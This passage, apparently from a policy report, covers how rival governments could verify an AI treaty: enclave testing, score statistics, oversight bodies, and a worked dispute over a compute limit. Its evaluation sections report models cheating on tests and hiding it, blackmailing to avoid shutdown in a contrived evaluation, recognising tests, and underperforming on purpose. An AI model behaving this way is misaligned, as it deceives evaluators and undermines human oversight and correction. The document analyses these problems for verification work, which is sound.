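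The 2026 trial is the best evidence so far that two organisations can test a secret model on secret questions, but it would not satisfy a hostile government. Google could not easily rewrite all the code that runs Gemini using public components, so nobody outside the company could inspect all of it. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code to check its hash. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so the developer helped to check its own test. The evaluator, a non-profit called AVERI, knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but neither the US nor the Chinese government would accept it from a company in the other country.

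Physical access is a bigger problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that enclaves are not designed to stop an attacker who can handle the hardware, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that their secrecy would hold against every state. Enclaves protect a customer against a cloud company that has a reputation to lose, whereas in a compliance dispute the accused state may own the building and have access to good engineers. A jointly guarded data centre, like the trusted cluster proposed for re-running training, would be much safer, but none exists yet.

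The scheme depends on a key from the chip maker, and the main makers of these enclaves, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are all American. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that the industry has no common standard for checking attestations from different makers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result harder to produce but secrets easier to steal, because a thief needs to break only one of the systems.

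Governments that distrust all of this hardware could send inspectors to watch the test. They could do so now, though it would expose more of the model.

### What 37 out of 50 shows

Suppose the body tests the model itself, and the model completes 37 of 50 hacking tasks, or 74%. That looks like a model over the 70% limit. But the 50 tasks are only a sample of all the tasks of that kind that someone could have written, and another 50 would have given a somewhat different score. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times out of 100. If *p* is the share of tasks completed, *n* is the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96, one common formula (Wilson's) puts the two ends of the interval at

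[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Tasks | Completed | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | 74% | 60% to 84% |
| 500 | 370 | 74% | 70% to 78% |
| 2,000 | 1,480 | 74% | 72% to 76% |

With 50 tasks, the limit lies well inside the interval, so the body can't tell whether the model is above or below it. With 500 tasks, the lower end of the interval falls almost exactly on the limit. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many tasks, and good hacking tasks are slow to write. Twenty small variations on one task also add much less information than twenty different tasks.

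The burden of proof can therefore decide the case. If the accuser had to prove that the model was over the limit, with the whole interval above 70%, the model would need to have completed at least 42 of the 50 tasks. If the developer had to prove that its model was under the limit, the model would need to have completed 28 or fewer. With any score from 29 to 41, the side with the burden of proof would lose.

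Drafters could avoid the statistics by defining the limit as 35 completed tasks on one fixed test. A score of 37 would then be over the limit whatever the model's true rate. Compliance would be easy to judge, but both governments would know that a model close to the limit would pass or fail partly by luck.

The same arithmetic limits what a repeat test can show about honesty. Suppose a state reported that a model succeeded on 31 of 50 tasks, and the body, using 50 fresh tasks, gets 37. If the model's true success rate were 68%, two honestly reported tests would differ by six or more tasks nearly a quarter of the time, so the gap is poor evidence of a lie. If the state reported 310 of 500 and the body gets 370, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The body would have good reason to suspect that the state had tested another model, used other conditions or falsified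 the score.

A developer can also mislead with genuine results by running a test several times and reporting only the score it prefers. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published the best. In a test for a dangerous ability, the developer would report the lowest score instead. If a model's true success rate is 74% and its developer runs five separate 50-task tests, the lowest score will average about 67%, which is under the limit. An attestation for that run would still be valid. This is why the records listed earlier include the raw results of every attempt. The evaluator should also control when the questions enter the enclave, so that the developer cannot practise on them.

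### Why honest testers get different scores

*Attestable Audits* shows how much the set-up of an evaluation can change the score, even when nobody cheats. Schnabl and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 a multiple-choice test of general knowledge called MMLU. The compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4%, or 57.4% if answers that the scoring software could not read are left out. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on an AI chip. The published figure for the same model, with five worked examples in each prompt, was 66.7%, about 15 points above the lowest score.

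The differences can be larger for agents, models that use tools and work through many steps. One team might give an agent a web browser and ten minutes per task, and another might give it a full set of hacking tools and ten hours. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), said that broader tests of such systems have many more sources of variation and called the result "a mess".

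An agreement can fix these conditions in advance, including the prompt, the tools, the time allowed, the number of attempts and how to treat unreadable answers. A panel could then limit itself to checking whether the state had followed them, as in the Mexican corn case. But fixed conditions make a test easier to judge without making it more accurate. If someone finds a better way to prompt the model in March, a score that a state honestly reported in January may be far below what the model can do by then.

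A high score proves more than a low one. A model that breaks into 42 of 50 test systems without cheating can hack. A model that breaks into only 10 may be unable to do better, or the testers may have lacked time, skill or the right tools. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to prove that testers brought out the full abilities of a sufficiently advanced model. In the second case, a fact-finding body should therefore report that the model completed 10 tasks under the listed conditions, not that it is incapable of the other 40.

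High scores can also mislead, because models sometimes cheat. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, all five models tried to cheat, at rates from about 8% to 14% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the exercise. The models did not reliably admit this afterwards, so someone has to review the full record of each run. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could stop a test automatically if a model altered the software around it, but this would not catch a model that looked up the answer online.

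Tests of how a model tends to behave are harder to interpret than tests of ability. In 2025 Anthropic gave models a fictional user's emails, which showed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. A model threatened to expose him. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the researchers had removed the milder options one by one until the model did something like this. The AI Security Institute had criticised this field for relying on anecdotes and for testing without hypotheses or control conditions. The researchers replied, reasonably, that extreme set-ups reveal real dangers. Their result shows that the model could blackmail someone in that situation, but it would be poor evidence for accusing a state of releasing a model that tends to blackmail people.

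### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it realises it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may not act on the suspicion, but if it suspects one nearly every time, testers have almost no results from cases where it did not.

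Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, describes Anthropic's concern that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either on people's instructions or without being told to. Instructions are the more serious possibility in a compliance dispute, because a state could train the model to hide a capability whenever a prompt looks like a test. The score would then be far too low even though every hash matched.

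Adjusting the score by a fixed amount would not correct it, because the direction of the error varies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. A ranking is not enough for a treaty limit, which applies to a single model's score.

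Evaluators have several ways to reduce the problem:

- **More realistic tests.** Testers can remove the oddities that give a test away, such as inconsistent data or obstacles that look planted. OpenAI warns that a test which seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so this work never ends.
- **Real conversations.** OpenAI researchers took about 1.3 million past conversations with users and had new models write the next reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, where a type of misbehaviour became clearly more or less common, this method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for standard tests. It suits common faults better than rare, dangerous abilities that ordinary users never ask for. The developer also holds the conversations, and a foreign inspector would have trouble checking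 that they were a fair sample.
- **Looking inside the model.** Anthropic researchers found internal patterns that seemed to represent suspicion of a test and then suppressed them. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that bad behaviour increased in some cases, though the model still did at least as well as earlier ones. This is promising, but it requires access to the parameters, and the UN board's doubts about verifying a model's inner workings apply here too.
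- **Extra training.** Evaluators can train a copy of the model on the dangerous task and see whether its score rises suddenly. Scher and Thiergart think this may require evaluators to work in a data centre that both sides trust, because it takes much deeper access than asking questions.

Governments can also look for signs that a rival is using a much more capable model than the one it submitted, for example in its economy or its armed forces. Scher and Thiergart point out that two of the most important uses, cyber operations and AI research, might be hard to see from outside.

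The best defence is probably to combine these methods and report the results of each separately. If a model does badly on a standard test, on a disguised one and after extra training, a hidden ability becomes much less likely, though a body still could not rule it out.

### The European Commission's power to test models

The European Commission has the closest thing to a legal power to do this work. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which is few for so many models but more than most of the panels described earlier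 had.

So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information, both dated 29 August. One went to the developers of some of the most advanced models, whom the Commission has not named, and asked about safety, security, monitoring and independent testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers are not good enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. No such evaluation appears to have taken place yet, so nobody knows how well this power works against a company that resists.

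The European Commission is advised by a scientific panel of 60 independent members, who serve for two years and whose job includes evaluation methods, according to the Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's AI Office also held a workshop on how to judge whether outside evaluators are qualified and independent, and published a report on the results, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The report could be a starting point for drawing up a roster for an AI treaty.

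The Commission's steps are in a sensible order, because a written answer gives later testers something specific to check. But the Commission's power would be hard to copy in a treaty. A company submits to an evaluation because it wants to sell to Europeans, and the Commission can bar it from that market. Two governments accusing each other have no comparable leverage. The Act also does not apply to AI systems used only for military or national security purposes, which a rival would most want to test.

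### Evaluators inside the laboratory

All of these tests assess a finished model, usually for a few weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies permanently, with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work in the banks they oversee. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

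Anthropic committed to the idea without a law requiring it. By mid-October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

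The redaction rule is good, and a treaty body could use a similar one for inspection reports. The arrangement's weakness is that the company chooses its own evaluators. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the company doesn't pay it.

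Such evaluators would be most valuable to a fact-finding body as witnesses. Someone who worked in the building could say how many times the developer ran a test, whether the staff made a serious effort to get a high score, and whether the company changed the model before release. Outsiders can hardly establish any of this from an attestation. Any dated notes the evaluators kept would be harder to dismiss than their memories a year later. The hormones case suggests that these evaluators should not also sit on the panel.

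Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's evaluators work in its laboratories, so each would have to rely on its own evaluators. China's voluntary AI safety framework lists models that deceive evaluators as a risk and calls for developers to check safety during training, according to The Indian Express, but the binding rules described earlier do not provide for embedded evaluators. Unless that changed, a fact-finding body could question independent witnesses about a test in San Francisco, but only company staff and regulators about one in Hangzhou.

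## Designing a body for an AI agreement, with a worked case

Testimony, logs and test scores are of little use until someone has the authority to collect them and decide what they establish. Researchers have written much less about that authority than about sensors and chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an AI agreement into rules, institutions that enforce the rules and settle disputes, and technical mechanisms, but cover only the mechanisms. Scher and Thiergart also leave out enforcement. That is reasonable for technical papers, but negotiators would have to decide who finds the facts, who applies the agreement to them, and who can block either step.

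### An inspectorate on the IAEA model

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor countries' own rules for advanced AI. National regulators would presumably deal with the companies, and the agency would check on the regulators. Article III of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* commits its parties to creating a new agency, because no existing agency could do the job. The IAEA was more than ten years old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new duties, but an AI agency would have to hire and train its staff first. The OPCW had four years to do this, between the signing of its convention in 1993 and its entry into force in 1997, and AI changes a great deal in four years.

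Hiring would also be expensive. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also makes its inspectors leave after seven years, so it loses experienced people.

Their own proposal is an organisation modelled on the OPCW, except that the remote monitoring they favour could trigger an inspection automatically, without any government having to make an accusation. They argue that governments rarely challenge a state that has a powerful ally. Automatic triggers are a good answer to the problem of challenge inspections that nobody requests, but false-alarm rates would have to be very low, or inspectors would spend most of their time at innocent sites. The proposal leaves open who would rule on a breach after the inspection.

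If the agency copied the IAEA, its inspectors would find the facts and a board of member states would vote on whether they amounted to non-compliance. The accused state could refuse to let the inspectors in, but it could not block the vote alone if the board decided by majority, as the IAEA's Board can. The United States and China might insist on consensus instead, which would give each of them a veto.

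*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would give more power to technical staff. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of a developer's models, security and management, and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. This avoids a slow vote by governments. But most of these institutes are government bodies, so the accused state's own institute might belong to the network judging it, and no separate body would check whether the auditors had the facts right.

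History is not very encouraging for any of these plans. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

### Private commissions of two governments

An agreement between only the United States and China might have no agency. The Cold War model is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972 to deal with questions about their first nuclear arms agreements, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and advisers, and the two delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year. Either side could raise anything the other had done that looked ambiguous.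 The commission had no inspectors and could not rule against either government. Its proceedings stayed private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them.

Each government therefore found its own facts, mostly with satellites and other intelligence. This would be easier if the treaty protected such monitoring. In the database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used, all ten clauses against interfering with monitoring and all seven bans on concealment come from treaties between two parties. An AI agreement could easily copy both, for example by forbidding a state to hide a data centre's cooling equipment from satellites.

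The commission worked best when a government could change its behaviour without admitting anything. In 1973 and 1974 the United States noticed that a Soviet air defence radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles during tests, which could have helped turn an air defence system into a missile defence. American officials raised this in the commission, and the activity soon stopped. The Soviet side complained that the shelters American crews had put over missile silos during building work blocked the view of satellites. The United States denied hiding anything but later made the shelters about half as big. In 1976 Soviet officials admitted that they had missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers, and finished the work within months.

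Neither government would probably have given way so easily in public. Privacy also let the accuser describe what it had seen without showing the world what its satellites could do.

The commission was much less effective when one side would not back down. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, and this one was deep inland. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft. The two delegations could not resolve the matter, and the Reagan administration made the accusation public in 1984. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989.

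For six years, nobody independent had stated the facts. Legislators and allies had to choose between the two governments' accounts, and the commission's privacy made it easy for critics to suspect the worst. Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, compared the commission to a carpet under which Soviet violations had been swept. His criticism had some merit in the case of Krasnoyarsk, though it was unfair to the commission's work in the 1970s.

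New START had a similar body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, in which American and Russian officials decided by consensus, as Wasil and colleagues describe. The commission could do nothing if either country stayed away. Russia postponed a session due in November 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later.

The closest AI equivalent is the coordinating group proposed in IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, with subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. The proposal includes consultation and review after an incident, and its format comes partly from regular talks between the American and Chinese armed forces about safety at sea. Such a dialogue would be a good place to ask about an odd reading from a data centre, and governments could start it without a treaty. The think tank IFP similarly recommends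 that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. However, a review by two governments produces an agreed account only if both want one.

### Joint secretariats, auditors and proofs

In War on the Rocks, Daley proposes a technical secretariat that the two governments would run jointly. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The secretariat would receive narrow reports of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and request managed access if the evidence suggested non-compliance. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences.

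This would leave much less to argue about during a dispute, but someone still has to decide whether the facts fit the definition. If both governments must agree on this decision, the accused government can block it, as the Soviet Union could in Geneva.

The definition also has to be precise enough for a panel to apply. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that agreed warning signs, such as an unusual increase in computing power, should make both sides slow down before an AI system becomes dangerous. A panel would have great difficulty deciding what counts as "unusual", but it could apply a threshold such as a threefold increase within six months.

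Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Auditors could establish many of the facts in a dispute over an evaluation. But an auditor normally judges a company against a standard, so a treaty must also say who decides whether the company's government has broken its promise to another government.

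In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers discuss how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary, and acknowledge that the mechanisms vary in maturity. For a fact-finding body, these correspond roughly to evidence from people with access, from calculations or cryptographic records, and from chips, cables and meters. All three supply facts but don't settle legal questions. The accused can obstruct them by turning inspectors away, refusing to produce a proof or disconnecting a device. A body that uses several approaches is harder to mislead, because the accused has to obstruct all of them and explain each refusal.

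AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes relying heavily on human inspectors. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. The article is probably right that this could work without years of research, since someone who has read a company's messages for months will know whether it trained a large model. But this access would also expose nearly everything that managed access protects, and neither government has shown any sign of accepting that.

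| Design | Who finds the facts | Who applies the agreement | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate like the IAEA | Its inspectors | A board of member states | The accused at the gate; a majority of the board, or one member if it needs consensus |
| Network of safety institutes | Auditors under the network | The network | Any government that stops its institute or companies cooperating |
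| Bilateral commission | Each government, separately | Both governments, by consensus | Either government |
| Joint secretariat | The secretariat, from records and managed access | Whoever the governments name to apply the agreed definition | Either government, if decisions need both |

A workable body for two rivals could combine parts of these arrangements. The joint secretariat would keep records and send inspectors. Private talks would give the accused government a chance to fix the problem. A panel would state the facts and apply the agreement, so that neither government could block a finding by withholding consent.

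### State B's complaint

Suppose State A has declared a data centre with 40,000 chips, 28,000 in hall 1 and 12,000 in hall 2. On 1 June, State B complains that the site carried out an undeclared training run above 10^26 operations between 1 March and 29 April. State B has thermal images showing steady heat for those 60 days, and a statement from an engineer who left the operator in May and says that most of the chips were working on one model. State A replies that no run came close to the limit.

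State A is telling the truth, but nobody outside the country knows this yet. Hall 1 spent the 60 days on a single training run of about 6.5 × 10^25 operations. Hall 2 ran a finished model for State A's armed forces. The suspicion was still reasonable, because a run using every chip would have crossed the limit at about 49% utilization, as in the earlier example.

The agreement contains the rules suggested earlier. Operators must keep a fixed list of records, and a state must use those records to show that a declared site stayed within the limit. If nobody can establish how heavily some chips were used, the panel assumes 60% utilization.

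| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | State B files its complaint, and the duty to preserve records begins |
| 2 | The operator sends hashes of its records; private talks open |
| 4 | Screeners decide whether the complaint can go ahead |
| 5–6 | Inspectors count racks and seal the cable routes between the halls |
| 10 | The panel takes office |
| 12 | The panel requests records |
| 22 | Records are due |
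| 25–28 | Managed access |
| 40 | Draft technical report |
| 50 | Comments are due |
| 60 | Finding |

Sixty days is ambitious, since even the sandeel tribunal, which was fairly quick, took 185. It is feasible only if the secretariat, the roster of panelists and the method of calculation exist before anyone complains.

**Preservation (days 0 to 2).** The operator must preserve job records, checkpoints, meter readings and network data from February to May, which includes a month on either side of the alleged run. It keeps the files and sends the secretariat only their hashes. The duty applies automatically because waiting for the panel to order preservation would allow at least ten more days of routine deletion. Even so, the March network data could be gone before the complaint arrives. Their loss is a breach if the agreement required the operator to keep them. Without that requirement, the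 panel may never find out whether the two halls worked together.

The private talks run alongside the case and pause its deadlines only if both governments agree. State A could use them to explain hall 2 without mentioning the armed forces in a public document. A settlement would end the case once both sides signed a short statement of what they had accepted and filed it with the secretariat. If the talks had no deadline, State A could prolong them for months by offering one clarification after another, though the settlement might be more generous.

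**Screening (day 4).** Under the rules suggested earlier, three neutral screeners let the complaint go ahead. If the two governments had voted instead, State A could have blocked it. An engineer who had never worked in the building might fool the screeners, and State A would then face a short, unnecessary visit. The screeners could reduce that risk with a database of public information on AI. Krawec proposes one based on the IAEA's system, which collects news, scientific papers and company announcements and updates twice a day. Independent researchers could build the AI version without any government's permission.

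**The first visit (days 5 and 6).** The secretariat sends inspectors before the panel exists. They count racks, photograph the cable routes between the halls and seal them, but do not look at any data. A single, longer visit after the records arrive would be cheaper and less intrusive, but by then the operator could have removed a link between the halls. The operator could also do this in the first five days. If the inspectors found empty cable trays, they could report them but probably could not say when the cables were removed.

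### Seating the panel and gathering evidence

The panel has five members. Each government appoints an engineer and a lawyer, and the fifth member is a neutral president who runs a large scientific computing centre. The two engineers and the president write the technical report, while all five members decide what the agreement requires. A panel of three lawyers with outside experts would be easier to assemble, but none of its voting members could repeat the calculation.

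The president is probably the hardest member to appoint. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues for verifiers from countries without frontier AI companies, because those countries have no laboratory of their own to favour and less use for a rival's secrets. It recommends Australia, but admits that Beijing would find it hard to see Australia as neutral because of its alliance with the United States. For a US–Chinese dispute, the two governments should agree on several possible presidents when they sign the treaty, and draw one by lot when a case starts.

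If State A has appointed nobody by day 10, the secretariat draws State A's two members from the roster, so that State A can't stop the case by doing nothing. Another risk is that the national members vote for their own side on every question, which would leave the president to decide alone. The report should therefore show how each engineer reached a figure, so that readers can see whether the disagreement is about the evidence.

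On day 12 the panel asks for records that answer four questions:

- Which chips worked on the alleged run, and for how long?
- Did it start from an earlier model, or continue after 29 April?
- How many operations did it take?
- Did hall 2 contribute?

If the panel asked for everything the operator recorded in those 60 days, it would be less likely to miss something, but State A would have a good reason to refuse. On the same day, State B explains how it would calculate the total from the records. If the operator sends millions of lines in an unreadable format, the panel should give it three days to supply the software and treat a second failure as a refusal.

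Managed access begins on day 25, after the technical members have read the records and worked out what is missing. In hall 1 the operator reruns several saved segments of training on the original chips while inspectors time them. For hall 2, software that both governments have examined reads the sealed network data and reports only whether traffic between the halls ever exceeded an agreed limit, so the inspectors don't see what the armed forces were doing.

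Rerunning the segments on a cluster that both governments trust would give better evidence, but no such cluster exists. If a rerun gives a different result from the saved one, the technical members have to find out whether the cause is a rounding difference, a fault or a false record. Four days may not be enough for that, so the panel should be able to extend the deadline once, by ten days.

### The draft report and the comments

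The draft technical report of day 40 sets out the evidence, the calculation and anything the members could not establish. It contains no finding on whether State A broke the agreement. Both governments receive the draft. The operator receives the parts about its own site so that it can point out trade secrets, but the panel decides what to remove.

The panel could save twenty days by skipping the comment period, but the people most likely to notice a mistake in the calculation work for the accused company. The comment period would also let State A send thousands of new records on day 49, too late for anyone to check them. The panel should accept late records only if State A could not have produced them by day 22, or if State B agrees to give the panel more time.

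Leaks are also likely. A leaked draft does more damage if it omits a member's doubts, as the OPCW learned from the Douma case, so the draft should include any dissent from the start.

On day 60 the panel publishes its finding with a short explanation and sends the full technical report only to the two governments. Publishing the finding departs from the practice of the old consultative commission, and State A may dislike it even if the finding is favourable. But if the finding stayed private, each government could describe it however it liked.

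### Full cooperation

State A hands over the records and allows every check. The job records show that one training run used all of hall 1 for 60 days, started from random parameters and did not continue afterwards. The timed segments show a utilization of 43% to 47%, which means the run used 6.2 to 6.8 × 10^25 operations. The model's records are consistent with this, since it used 180 billion parameters for each of 60 trillion tokens, and six times the product of those numbers is about 6.5 × 10^25. The software detected no traffic between the halls close to the amount that shared training would need. Hall 2 could not have crossed the limit alone, since even at full speed its chips could do only 6.2 × 10^25 operations in 60 days.

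The panel could sign this sentence:

> One training run of 6.2 to 6.8 × 10^25 operations took place in hall 1. We found no evidence that hall 2 contributed to it. State A had no duty to declare the run.

The finding is worded "we found no evidence" because nobody can yet completely rule out a forged network record. State B was right about the training run but mistaken about its size. It should not have to pay for the inspection, because governments would rarely complain if they risked a bill for every honest mistake.

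### Partial access

Now suppose State A opens hall 1 but refuses any check on hall 2, including the network data, because the data would show when its armed forces were busiest. The inspectors' photographs from day 5 show cables between the halls fast enough for shared training, but not whether anyone used them in March.

At the assumed 60% utilization, hall 2 could have added 3.7 × 10^25 operations. Together with the highest estimate for hall 1, that makes about 1.05 × 10^26, which is just over the limit. To cross it, hall 2 would have had to run at more than 50% utilization, which is unusual for a large training run. The panel could sign this:

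> A training run in hall 1 used 6.2 to 6.8 × 10^25 operations. We could not establish whether hall 2 contributed, and we think it is unlikely but possible that the total exceeded 10^26.

The panel should define "unlikely", perhaps as a probability below one third, as the climate panel does.

State A has the legal burden of proving that the site stayed within the limit, and it has not done so. But the gap in its evidence is small, and State A may have a real military reason for it. The panel should give State A another 30 days to prove the one missing fact another way. For example, State A could release only the highest traffic figure for the whole period, which would reveal very little about daily operations. If it refuses, the agreed consequence could be a permanent traffic meter on the cables, which would prevent the same dispute next year but would not settle what happened in March.

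### Refusal

In the last version, State A turns the inspectors away on day 5 and sends no records. The panel still has the chip register and meter readings that State A filed before the dispute, the thermal images, and the engineer's testimony. She is convincing about the single model but never saw a utilization figure. The evidence makes a large training run probable. The refusal adds some weight, but the panel can't determine from it whether the chips ran at 40% or 50%, which the whole case depends on.

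> State A broke its duty to produce records and has not shown that the site stayed within the limit. A large training run probably took place, but we cannot establish that it exceeded 10^26 operations.

State B will want stronger wording, and its newspapers will probably print it. The panel should not adopt it, because State A is innocent in this example, and a guilty State A that refused everything would have left the panel with the same evidence.

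State A has certainly breached its duty to produce records, and the consequences should follow from that breach. The agreement might let State B withhold its own declarations until State A complies, or end State A's right to request inspections. Either should be considerably worse for State A than a meter on some cables. If partial access and refusal carried the same penalty, a government with something to protect in hall 2 would have no reason to open hall 1.
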